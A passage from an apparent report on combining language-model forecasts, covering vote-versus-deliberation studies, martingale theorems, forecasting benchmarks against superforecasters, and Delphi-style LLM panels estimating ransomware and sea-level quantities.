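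Douven tried to learn such weights from 160 earlier questions. On the 94 later ones, a simple weighted formula scored 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the plain mean of all 15 models. The size of a model's weight correlated with how unusual its errors were and had almost no relation to its accuracy. Nine of the 15 weights were negative. Douven takes this as evidence that the formula uses differences between the models' errors.

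This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a score of 0.241 is barely better than the score from answering 50% every time. A formula that used only two models, and could only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%, did almost as well, at 0.243. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from making the forecasts less extreme.

### From the silicon crowd to current standings

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) reports the best-known early result on pooling models. It compared the median forecast of twelve models with the forecasts of a crowd of 925 humans on 31 yes-or-no questions from a live forecasting tournament, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. But as *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) points out, 31 questions are too few to detect a modest difference. The humans were also a general tournament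 crowd, which is considerably less accurate than the best forecasters.

The best systems have since roughly matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets.

The human data in this comparison is limited. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems on different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this use of a fixed baseline, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's data, the superforecasters' market score is based on only 57 resolved questions.

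Metaculus avoids the problem by having people and bots forecast the same new questions. It pools the forecasts within each of two teams, ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and the ten best bots, mostly by taking the median, and then compares the teams. The table shows the bot team's average score per question relative to the Pros, as reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

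| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Individual Pros still had an edge, with four of the ten beating every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in late August in the summer's Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to both. De Neufville works with one of the competing companies.

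### How much of this comes from aggregation

Metaculus tested teams of different sizes after the spring tournament. The top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. The four-bot team did best, but the differences among these small teams were within the noise. Larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. These results, like Wilson's figures, indicate that a few good forecasters are better than a large crowd of mixed quality.

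A gain of about 2.5 points is useful, but the bot team improved by almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Metaculus pooled ten bots in both tournaments, so pooling across bots can't explain the improvement. Better models and better research probably account for most of it.

Aggregation contributes more in total than the 2.5 points, because many bots already pool answers internally. The spring winner combined several runs, and *AI forecasting in 2026* found that 86% of the autumn 2025 prizewinners it surveyed aggregated multiple forecasts. Alur and colleagues call this essential, because a single run may miss a key fact or settle on the wrong base rate. None of these sources measures how much accuracy a top system would lose if it used only one run of one model.

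Search seems to matter more. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that when Alur's team removed search in a live test, the Brier score became 3.6 times worse.

Some of the leading systems also use an aggregate of human opinion. Murphy notes that his own system and the three leading ones he compared it with, including an earlier version of Cassi's, all received the current market or crowd forecast in their prompts for market questions. Repeating that forecast would have given a Brier score of about 0.034 on his 200 market questions. His system scored about 0.026, and the difference was not statistically significant. High scores on such questions are therefore weak evidence of how the same systems would do where no crowd forecast exists, as with the hospital.

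## Letting models read and respond to each other's answers

Averaging can dilute a good answer as well as a bad one. In Murphy's "Gulf of America" question, the mean largely hid the best of the five forecasts. If the five runs had read each other's reasoning and then answered again, the other four might have moved towards the right answer, or the best run might have moved towards theirs.

Most papers call this procedure multi-agent debate. The models usually don't take opposing sides, so deliberation is a better name.

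### How a round works

The usual protocol has four steps:

1. Each member of the panel answers the question independently.
2. The software sends each member the other members' answers and reasoning.
3. All the members revise at the same time, with the question, the others' answers and their own previous answer in their context.
4. The software takes a majority vote on the revised answers, or the median if they are numbers.

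Steps 2 and 3 can be repeated before the vote. In a sparse version, each member reads only some of the other members' answers. In a centralised version, one member reads all the answers and writes the revised answer.

The best-known early version comes from Du and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that this kind of deliberation improved answers to reasoning problems. They and others also found that it beat a plain majority vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested that comparison with copies of Qwen2.5-7B on school arithmetic problems. With Du's method of extracting the final answer from each reply, deliberation scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When Choi's team told the models to write the final answer in a fixed format, deliberation scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Some of the early advantage may therefore have come from software misreading the models' first answers, as in some reports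 of self-correction.

### Voting compared with deliberation

Choi and colleagues then compared five voting models with five deliberating ones on seven tests. These covered random sums, school arithmetic problems, medicine, formal logic, common sense, choosing the most likely continuation of a text, and choosing the better of two chatbot replies. The table shows average accuracy.

| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
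|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 0.721 | 0.620 |
| Vote of five models | 0.769 | 0.724 |
| Two rounds of revision, then a vote | 0.738 | 0.693 |
| Three rounds | 0.711 | 0.679 |
| Five rounds | 0.705 | 0.676 |

Voting beat deliberation with both models, and extra rounds made deliberation worse. But voting's lead with Qwen at two rounds depends heavily on the 100 random sums, where voting got 99 right and deliberation got 76. On the other six tests, voting scored 0.732 and deliberation 0.734. With Llama, voting still led by about 2.5 points without the sums.

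In smaller checks with Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4, voting scored within about 1.5 points of deliberation in which every member read every other member's answers. Deliberation scored higher than voting, 84.2% to 82.4%, when five Qwen models had roles such as doctor and psychologist for the medical questions.

### Two theorems

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of belief. Each member has a weight for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. For example, a member with weights of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time.

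Their first theorem is about voting. Suppose there are *K* possible answers, the right one is the likeliest, and its probability is Δ higher than the runner-up's. If *N* members answer independently and *N* is greater than *K*/Δ², then

*P*(vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp[−*N*(Δ/√*K* − 1/√*N*)²].

The proof uses the fact that the vote can go wrong only if the vote shares differ from the true probabilities by at least Δ in total, which becomes exponentially less likely as *N* grows. The right answer must be more probable than any other answer, but its probability can be below one half.

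The theorem doesn't apply to most small panels. With four options and a 10-point lead, it requires more than 400 voters. A second version covers panels of any size whose members are each right with probability *p* above one half. It puts the chance that the majority is right at no less than 1 − exp[−2*N*(*p* − ½)²]. For five members who are each right 60% of the time, this bound is only 9.5%, while the exact figure is 68%. The theorem therefore explains why voting helps, but not how much it helps with five models. It also assumes that answers are independent, which is true of copies of one model only in a limited sense.

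The second theorem is about deliberation. Suppose the member with weights 3 and 2 reads one peer's answer and adds 1 to the weight of that answer. The peer has the same beliefs, so it gives the right answer with probability 0.6, and the member's belief rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 the peer gives the wrong answer, and the belief falls to 3/6. The expected belief is

0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6,

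exactly where it started. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. The general proof is just as short. If the weights add up to *S* and the member reads *n* peers who are each right with probability *p*, its expected belief is (*pS* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*) = *p*. The theorem requires only that the peers' average belief in the right answer equals the member's own.

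Letting models read and respond to each other's answers can make their majority vote less accurate even if each model's own accuracy stays the same. If five models are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. If discussion leads all five to the same answer and each is still right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time, because the models no longer make independent errors that the vote can cancel out.

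Choi and colleagues report that members' average accuracy stayed essentially flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. This holds for most of their tests, but on formal logic Qwen's accuracy fell from 49% to 40% between the first and fifth rounds. The series also seems to begin after the first exchange, since its first figure for the random sums is 54%, while a single Qwen model got 81% of them right. If it does, the first exchange lowered accuracy considerably on that test, and the theorem doesn't explain the drop.

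### Whether right answers persuade more than wrong ones

The theorem assumes that peers are no better informed than the member reading their answers, and that a right answer adds no more weight than a wrong one. If either assumption fails, deliberation is no longer neutral. A peer that is right 80% of the time would raise the expected belief in the example from 0.6 to 0.633. If the peer is right only 60% of the time, but its right answers add a weight of 2 and its wrong ones add 1, the expected belief would rise to 0.629.

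In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the second assumption with five copies of GPT-4o. The copies disagreed on about 1,000 of 4,900 multiple-choice questions. Each copy then answered those questions again under three separate conditions: without seeing the others' answers, after seeing only their answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

Members changed 37% of their answers without seeing anyone else's, so much of the change in a deliberation may be unrelated to the peers. Among the answers that stayed the same in this check, 29% changed to a peer's answer when the member saw the peers' answers. Of those 960 changes, 349 were from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

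Right answers persuaded members more often than wrong ones. After adjustment for how many peers already agreed with the member, wrong members switched to a peer's right answer 33% of the time, while right members switched to a peer's wrong answer 24% of the time. When members also saw the reasoning behind the answers, these rates rose to 40% and 32%.

Exchanging answers and reasoning did not make the group's majority vote more accurate than reconsidering alone did. The vote was right on 76.22% of all the questions at first, and on 77.35% after the members reconsidered, whether or not they saw their peers' responses. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected 107 majority votes, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more tokens.

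One reason is that almost half of the wrong members who had kept their answers when reconsidering alone had no peer with the right answer. Another is that accuracy depended heavily on how many peers were right. When Hao and colleagues constructed sets of four peer answers, accuracy was 5.6% with no right peer, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three.

Models respond to the content of an argument as well as to how many peers support it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, showed two small open models correct and incorrect reasoning from peers, with the stated answers removed and the lengths matched. On average, the odds of the right answer were at least seven times higher after correct reasoning than after incorrect reasoning.

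But a model's written reasoning may not show what persuaded it. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) stopped models right after they read their peers' messages and forced them to answer before writing any reasoning. In Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the answers that would change during deliberation had already switched to their final value at that point, compared with 22% when the model reconsidered alone. Much of the reasoning a model writes after reading its peers' messages may therefore justify a choice it has already made.

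Some panels do worse than their best member. *SLMJury*, a 2026 test of small models as judges of other models' answers, found that a panel of Qwen3-4B and two weaker models scored 84.5%, while Qwen3-4B alone scored 87.8%. When three copies of Qwen3-4B deliberated at different temperatures, the member that was right abandoned its answer in 35% to 40% of the cases where the three initially disagreed. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested panels of ten identical models and found that members often adopted the most common answer even when each read only two peers' answers.

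### Agreement after deliberation

Agreement among ten models is weaker evidence if they discussed the question first. Batra and colleagues measured the difference with three open models of about 8 to 10 billion parameters. Three copies of each model either deliberated together or reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds.

After three rounds, deliberation was 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the first answers, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. All three copies also agreed on a wrong answer more often after deliberating than after each reconsidered on its own, by 3.1 to 7.4 points. When the copies first split two to one and later became unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

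Batra and colleagues used the correlation between the three copies' results to calculate how many independent voters the copies were equivalent to, as in the previous section. On questions where the copies had first disagreed, they were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of deliberation, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds in which each copy reconsidered alone.

The official should therefore keep the first-round estimates and judge the uncertainty from their spread. If ten estimates run from 2% to 15% before deliberation and from 6% to 8% afterwards, the range may have narrowed only because the instances copied each other.

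### Different starting answers

A panel can adopt a right answer only if a member proposes it at the start or works it out during the discussion. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, therefore drew ten answers from a model and started the discussion with five of them, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of questions for which the panel had at least one right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

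Their proof that this helps assumes much of what it needs to show, which is that deliberation is more likely to succeed when the panel starts with more distinct answers. Choosing for variety also discards information about how common each answer was. If seven of the ten samples give the right answer, two give a second answer and one gives a third, the chosen five will include at most three right ones. Across 26,624 ordinary deliberations per model, the number of distinct starting answers was also only very weakly correlated with the gain (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

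Zhao and colleagues created variety by making small random changes to a model's weights and choosing four of the resulting models that tended to get different questions right. In five runs, deliberation among these models improved on deliberation among ordinary copies by about 1 to 2 percentage points.

### Confidence that tracks correctness

Members could also give more weight to confident peers. Suppose the member with weights 3 and 2 adds 1.5 for a peer's right answer and 0.5 for a wrong one, because the peer tends to be more confident when it is right. The member's expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to 0.634. If the peer is more confident when it is wrong, and the added weights are reversed, the expected belief falls to 0.566.

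Zhu and colleagues prove the general result that the expected belief in the right answer rises if higher confidence goes with a higher chance of being right. Language models are often overconfident, so the team trained them to give confidence scores from 0 to 10 that matched their accuracy, and to use other models' scores when revising their answers. The table shows simple averages, as percentages, over the eight test results the paper reports.

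| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of five | 72.6 | 68.1 |
| Ordinary deliberation | 69.1 | 66.5 |
| Varied starting answers | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| Trained confidence | 74.2 | 70.3 |
| Both | 75.1 | 70.6 |

The comparison with voting somewhat overstates the new methods' advantage. The varied panels drew ten samples while the vote used five, and the confidence training also rewarded correct answers, which may have made the models better at answering the questions. A fairer comparison is with models that Zhu and colleagues trained to choose the best answer without using confidence. Starting from varied answers, those models averaged 73.1% and 69.3%, so using confidence added about 2.0 and 1.3 points.

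Models can also weight peers' answers by their track record. In all three of Batra's models, describing a peer as having a strong or a poor record on similar questions changed that peer's influence more than describing it as a professor or a member of the public. The records were only labels in the prompt, so a false record would presumably have had the same effect as a true one.

### Trained critique

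Members could also learn to judge each other's arguments. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add this to Choi's model by letting each member give extra weight to answers after examining the discussion. If this critique favours the right answer more than the member's current belief does, the expected belief rises by

δ/(*S* + *C*),

where δ is the extra weight the right answer receives beyond its current share, *S* is the total weight so far and *C* is the weight added in the round. In the running example, suppose the member adds 1 for the peer's answer and distributes another 1 by critique, giving an average of 0.8 to the right answer. Then δ is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the belief rises by 0.2/7, or about 0.029. With the same δ in the next round, it rises by 0.2/9, or about 0.022. The gains shrink as weight accumulates, while the members' answers become more alike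 and the vote does less to cancel their errors. The team uses these two effects to explain why accuracy often peaks after a few rounds and then falls.

To improve the critique, the team had a model solve math problems several times, showed it two of its own solutions that disagreed, and rewarded it for reaching the right final answer. With ordinary training, five copies of Qwen3-8B averaged 54.2% when they voted and 53.6% after one round of deliberation. With the new training, they averaged 56.7% when they voted and 61.6% after deliberation.

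A gain of 4.9 points over voting is large for this literature. But the training needed problems with known answers, and all the tests were mathematical. Nobody can reward a model in the same way for correctly criticising an estimate of one hospital's risk, although past forecasts with known outcomes might be used for training.

### Deliberation on forecasts

The most obvious reason for a panel to talk is to share information. If one member has read about the hospital's logins and another about its scanners, a vote can't show how either would have answered knowing both facts. Schneider and Schramm (2025) set out to test this in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, using 202 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from a Metaculus tournament.

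Each panel had three members, either one each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or three copies of one of them. An AI model summarised comments on Metaculus into three parts of background information. In some panels every member received all three parts, and in others each received a different one. The members forecast independently, read all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and then forecast again. The table shows the log loss of the panel's median forecast.

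| Panel | Information | Before | After | Change | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Identical models | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
| Identical models | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

The *p* column gives the chance of a change at least as large as the one observed if deliberation had no effect. Only one result is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the paper doesn't correct for testing four kinds of panel. A standard correction divides the threshold by four, to 0.0125, and that result is then no longer significant. Even if the effect is real, the improvement is only about 4%.

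The contrast between different and identical models is a little stronger than either result alone. With shared information, the changes differ by 0.040, or about 2.5 standard errors if the two results are independent. The contrast also fits the explanation that copies of one model have little new information to exchange. But Schneider and Schramm tested each kind of panel separately and did not plan this comparison.

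Schneider and Schramm expected deliberation to help most when members had different information, but it didn't, probably because the information was of little use. Members given one or all three parts of it did not forecast better than members given none by a statistically significant margin. Schneider and Schramm suggest that the summaries may have lost important detail or made the models overconfident, but they could not explain the result. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether deliberation can pool useful facts.

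The study also had no condition in which members forecast again without seeing each other's work, although Hao's results show that reconsidering alone can change many answers. The identical panels are a partial control, since they also reconsidered and did not improve. The paper's main comparison also does not show whether a different pooling rule, such as the mean of the first forecasts, would have produced the same gain without a second round.

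### When to add a second round

Zhao and colleagues divide the effect of deliberation into three parts, similar to the repair and break rates for a single model. Deliberation helps when it recovers a correct answer that some member gave but the vote didn't select, or finds one that no member gave. It hurts when it changes a correct vote result to a wrong one. Suppose the vote is correct on 70 of 100 questions, and at least one member has the correct answer on 15 of the other 30. If deliberation recovers six of those 15 answers, finds one new correct answer and makes four correct results wrong, the panel gains a net three correct answers. If it makes eight wrong instead of four, the panel loses a net one.

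Letting models respond to each other's answers can improve accuracy more than judging their first answers alone. Zhao and colleagues added a final judging step to four kinds of panel on five tests. Judging the first answers raised accuracy from 76.1% to 76.5%, while judging after two or three rounds of deliberation raised it to about 78.4%. Deliberation did not always help, even when a panel member had the right answer. On mathematics problems, panels based on the OLMo model had a right answer that the vote missed on 3% to 6% of questions, yet deliberation left them less accurate than the first vote.

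*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares Choi's neutral result with a theory by Hu and colleagues in which a single right answer can spread. Hu's model treats answers as clues to a hidden idea, so an answer that fits the true idea much better than any other can outweigh several less informative ones, whereas Choi's model counts every answer equally. Which theory applies depends on whether any model in the panel has a distinctly better answer and whether the others can recognise it.

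Yoa's team had one model answer first and brought in others only if its token probabilities indicated uncertainty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 mathematics problems, this method scored 87.2% using about 1,100 tokens per question. A vote of seven scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and ordinary deliberation scored 74.8% with 11,800. The lead over voting is only four questions, so the saving in tokens is the clearer result.

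If the official has ten instances of one model that have all read the same two pages, the evidence favours taking the median of their first estimates and stopping. A second round is more promising if the first estimates disagree for reasons someone can check, and the panel either includes different models of similar ability or has members that found different facts. One such round is usually enough, since later rounds mostly increase agreement.

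When the panel disagrees because of a missing fact, it is simpler for the official's staff to verify the fact, add it to the shared evidence and ask ten fresh instances. These instances get the information without seeing the earlier members' conclusions. When members disagree about how to weigh the same facts, they need to see each other's reasons, and the Delphi method can control what they see, for example by hiding who gave which estimate.

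## Delphi panels made of language models

In a Delphi panel, an organiser collects the members' answers, sends everyone the same anonymous summary rather than the individual replies, and asks again. Researchers studied the method with people for decades before anyone tried it with language models, so there is some evidence about which parts help and why.

### The human method

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, a research institute set up to advise the US Air Force. In a 1951 study, they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50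 to 5,000 bombs. Further questionnaires narrowed the range to 167–360, but nobody could check whether the right number was in that range.

*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963), the first journal account of the method, reports a study that RAND had kept secret for ten years. The method's inventors gave their aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts.

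*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three features of the method and the problem each addresses. Anonymity limits the influence of dominant people. Controlled feedback keeps out irrelevant talk by having the organiser summarise each round before the next. The group's answer is a statistic, such as the median of the final estimates, so the group can reach a result without anyone having to give in. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version that used four questionnaires and invited anyone whose answer fell outside the middle half of the group's answers to defend or reconsider it.

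### What trials with people found

In 1968, Dalkey's team tested the Delphi method on students, using questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but could make an informed guess. The team told them the group's median and quartiles (the values that mark off the middle half of the answers) and asked again. Across 220 questions, the group median became more accurate on 89, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80.

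The comparison with face-to-face discussion was less clear. When two groups of five alternated between the two methods, questionnaires gave the better answer on 13 of 20 questions, which could easily be chance. In another experiment, anonymous feedback improved eight medians and worsened four. The same people then discussed the questions in groups of two or three, which improved nine medians and worsened eight.

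Dalkey attributes part of the gain to the fact that people who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. Suppose the right figure is 3%, three well-informed members say 2%, 3% and 4%, and two others say 10% and 16%. The mean is 7%. If only the last two move halfway towards the mean, it falls to 5.8%. If all five move halfway, the spread halves but the mean is still 7%. Feedback of this kind therefore works best when the less informed members move more, which is hard to achieve when every member is the same model.

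Agreement also became a worse guide to accuracy after feedback. In the first round, the average error rose roughly in proportion to the spread of the answers. Feedback narrowed the spread more than it reduced the error. When the first median was very accurate, a second round tended to make it worse. In *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968), most of the narrowing came between the first and second rounds.

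Dalkey's team also tried passing on the reasons people gave for outlying estimates, and accuracy did not improve. This casts some doubt on the language-model versions, which rely heavily on written reasons, although students guessing at almanac figures may not have had very good reasons to share.

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments on the method and found that Delphi groups beat a simple statistical combination of separate answers in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. They had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. These counts don't show how large the gains were, and Rowe and Wright warn that laboratory versions often differed from the original method in the panelists' expertise and the feedback they received.

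RAND itself had published a much harsher assessment, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. The later experiments answer part of this criticism, but *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, written to accompany the 1999 review, still noted how few validation studies there were. The evidence from human panels suggests that Delphi gives a modest average gain over separate answers but makes the answers to many individual questions worse.

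### Cooke's method and IDEA

Two other procedures for human experts make different choices about contact and weighting.

| | Delphi | IDEA | Cooke's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| What experts learn of each other's views | An anonymous summary | Estimates, then open discussion | Nothing, in the basic form |
| Estimates per question | Two or more | Two | Usually one |
| How the organiser combines them | Usually the median | Arithmetic average | Weights based on test questions |

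IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The open discussion helps to clear up misunderstandings.

*Automating AI Expert Consensus* (Bell and Longshore, 2025) describes Cooke's method, in which experts make separate assessments and a statistical model weights them. Each expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, so the true answer should fall below the lowest figure 5% of the time and above the highest 5%. The experts do this for the questions of interest and for test questions whose answers only the organiser knows. Experts get the most weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the true answer about as often as they should.

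A simpler version gives everyone equal weight and averages their probability distributions. If one expert is sure the risk is between 2% and 4% and another is sure it is between 10% and 14%, the combined range runs from 2% to 14%. Averaging the endpoints instead would give 6% to 9%, which neither expert believes.

The official could use test questions to weight different base models. The answers would have to be new enough that no model had seen them in training, or a model could score well from memory.

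### How Scalable Delphi works

The most thoroughly tested version for language models is Scalable Delphi, by Lorenz and Fritz. They give the chance that a ransomware attack on a regional hospital succeeds as an example of the questions it is meant for. It works as follows:

1. The user defines the quantity and supplies the evidence and assumptions.
2. The software creates five panelists by giving a model five personas. For cybersecurity, these are a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
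3. Each panelist separately gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons.
4. Another instance of the model acts as mediator. It reports the spread of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without naming anyone or recommending a number.
5. Each panelist reads the summary and revises or confirms its estimate.
6. The software combines the final estimates. It uses the mean for single values, the median when the estimates are skewed, and Cooke's equal-weight version for percentiles.

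A three-round Delphi study with human panelists typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a ten-question ransomware study with language models in about eleven minutes per model, for $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. An analyst can therefore rerun the panel whenever the evidence changes.

### Accuracy on security benchmarks

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on numbers they could check. They used three benchmarks that record the share of computer security tasks each AI agent completes. They hid one score at a time, showed the panel the other scores and descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the hidden score. Errors are in percentage points.

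| Benchmark | Correlation, GPT-5.1 | Correlation, Opus 4.1 | Error, GPT-5.1 | Error, Opus 4.1 | Error from averaging the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 0.95 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 0.98 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 0.93 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

These results come from a single round in which the panelists gave estimates and the software averaged them, with no mediator and no revision, so the high correlations don't show that a Delphi panel's repeated rounds make it more accurate. The benchmark tests also compared the panels with simple averages, not with one ordinary call to the same model, so they don't show what the five personas added.

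Memory doesn't seem to explain the accuracy. An early version of Cybench came out before the models' training cutoffs, but when Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall its scores without any context, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points on average and Opus 4.1 by 13.4.

The BountyBench correlation overstates how well a panel predicts for a different reason. The benchmark's three kinds of task differ greatly in difficulty. Most agents found almost none of the security flaws but repaired many of those they were shown, so a panel gets a high overall correlation partly by predicting which kind of task is easy. The correlation within a single kind of task averaged 0.71.

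Lorenz and Fritz then removed the names and descriptions of both the agents and the benchmark from the evidence, leaving only numbers. The correlations within tasks were 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. When they restored everything, the correlations were 0.71, 0.97 and 0.92. Most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' identities.

Hiding one score at a time tends to produce negative correlations like these. If three agents score 10%, 20% and 60%, the remaining two scores average 40% when the 10% is hidden and 15% when the 60% is hidden. A panel that guesses near the average of the scores it sees will therefore guess high when the hidden score is low. The test does show that the estimates depend on relevant evidence, which is the least a useful estimate must do.

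A panel estimating one agent's Cybench score could see the results of 19 other agents, many of them closely related to the one whose score was hidden. The official's task is harder because the official has no table of similar hospitals with known risks.

### Comparisons with human experts

Lorenz and Fritz repeated three studies in which human experts estimated quantities without a known answer, this time with two rounds. The model panelists kept their conversation history, including their earlier estimates, from one question to the next to match the experts' experience.

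In a 2025 study by Murray and colleagues, cybersecurity experts estimated how likely someone was to succeed in developing malware with the help of language models of increasing ability. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 must therefore have differed from the other panel by at least 11.6 points, which makes its closeness to the first less impressive. Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either human panel but ranked the five cases in the same order.

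The ransomware study by Barrett and colleagues (2025) asked about ten quantities. The models were close to the human medians on probabilities but not always on counts. One question started from a figure of 10 active criminal groups and asked how many there would be if they had the most capable AI. The human median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175. The models' written reasons didn't explain the gap between them, since both cited the same limits, such as law enforcement and a saturated market.

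In a 2019 study by Bamber and colleagues, specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, both language models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the specialists' median of 120. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. When Lorenz and Fritz added observations made after the original study, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates fell by 11% to 28%, but nobody knows whether that was the right amount.

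Across the three studies, the models agreed most with the human experts when the answer lay near a known starting figure, and least on distant extrapolations. This pattern can help readers decide which estimates need more scrutiny. Agreement is only indirect evidence of accuracy, though, because the experts may be wrong and the models have learned from much of the literature that experts read.

### An ambiguous question about ransoms

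In the ransomware study, the written record showed that most model panelists read one question differently from the human experts. According to the information sheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question asked for the mean ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts estimated the average among victims who pay, which was the intended quantity. Four of the five panelists in each model's panel instead started from 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000, the average over all victims, which fits the literal wording of the question.

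The mistake would have lowered the expected payment per attack from $165,000 to $49,500. The risk model had a separate step for the chance that a victim pays, so using $165,000 as the size of a ransom would have counted that 30% chance twice.

The table shows median first-round estimates in thousands of dollars for the least and most capable AI in the study.

| Panel | Least capable AI | Most capable AI |
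|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, original question | 180 | 220 |
| GPT-5.1, clarified question | 575 | 700 |
| Opus 4.1, original question | 175 | 575 |
| Opus 4.1, clarified question | 575 | 1,000 |
| Human experts | 550 | 750 |

In GPT-5.1's panel, the problem was visible in the written reasons, where one panelist explained that its starting figure already included the 30% payment rate. Opus 4.1's written reasons didn't mention the calculation. It appeared only in the reasoning traces, the working text that a model produces before its reply, so someone who read only the finished answers would have missed it.

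Feedback did not fix the misunderstanding, and in one panel it made it worse. The mediator told Opus 4.1's panelists that the estimates averaged $254,000 and that one expert's was notably higher. That expert, the only one who had started from the intended quantity, cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier. Its counterpart in GPT-5.1's panel kept its estimate and suggested that the others were confusing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

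Once Lorenz and Fritz stated the quantity clearly, all ten panelists started within 6% of $550,000. Opus 4.1 still gave much higher figures than the experts for the most capable AI, but the disagreement was now about AI. The official's staff should therefore check the first-round reasons for signs that panelists are interpreting the question differently, and correct the wording before any second round.

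### Personas, base models and agreement

On the ransomware questions, first-round estimates differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model and 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models fell only to 4.4.

If the official used five personas on one model, their final answers might fall within half a point of each other and look very certain. Five personas on another model might look just as certain about an answer more than four points away. Each panel in this experiment used one base model, and its members read only their own panel's summary, so the feedback would not have drawn the two models together. The result shows that agreement within a panel doesn't remove the base model's bias, but it doesn't show that members of a mixed panel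 would keep their differences.

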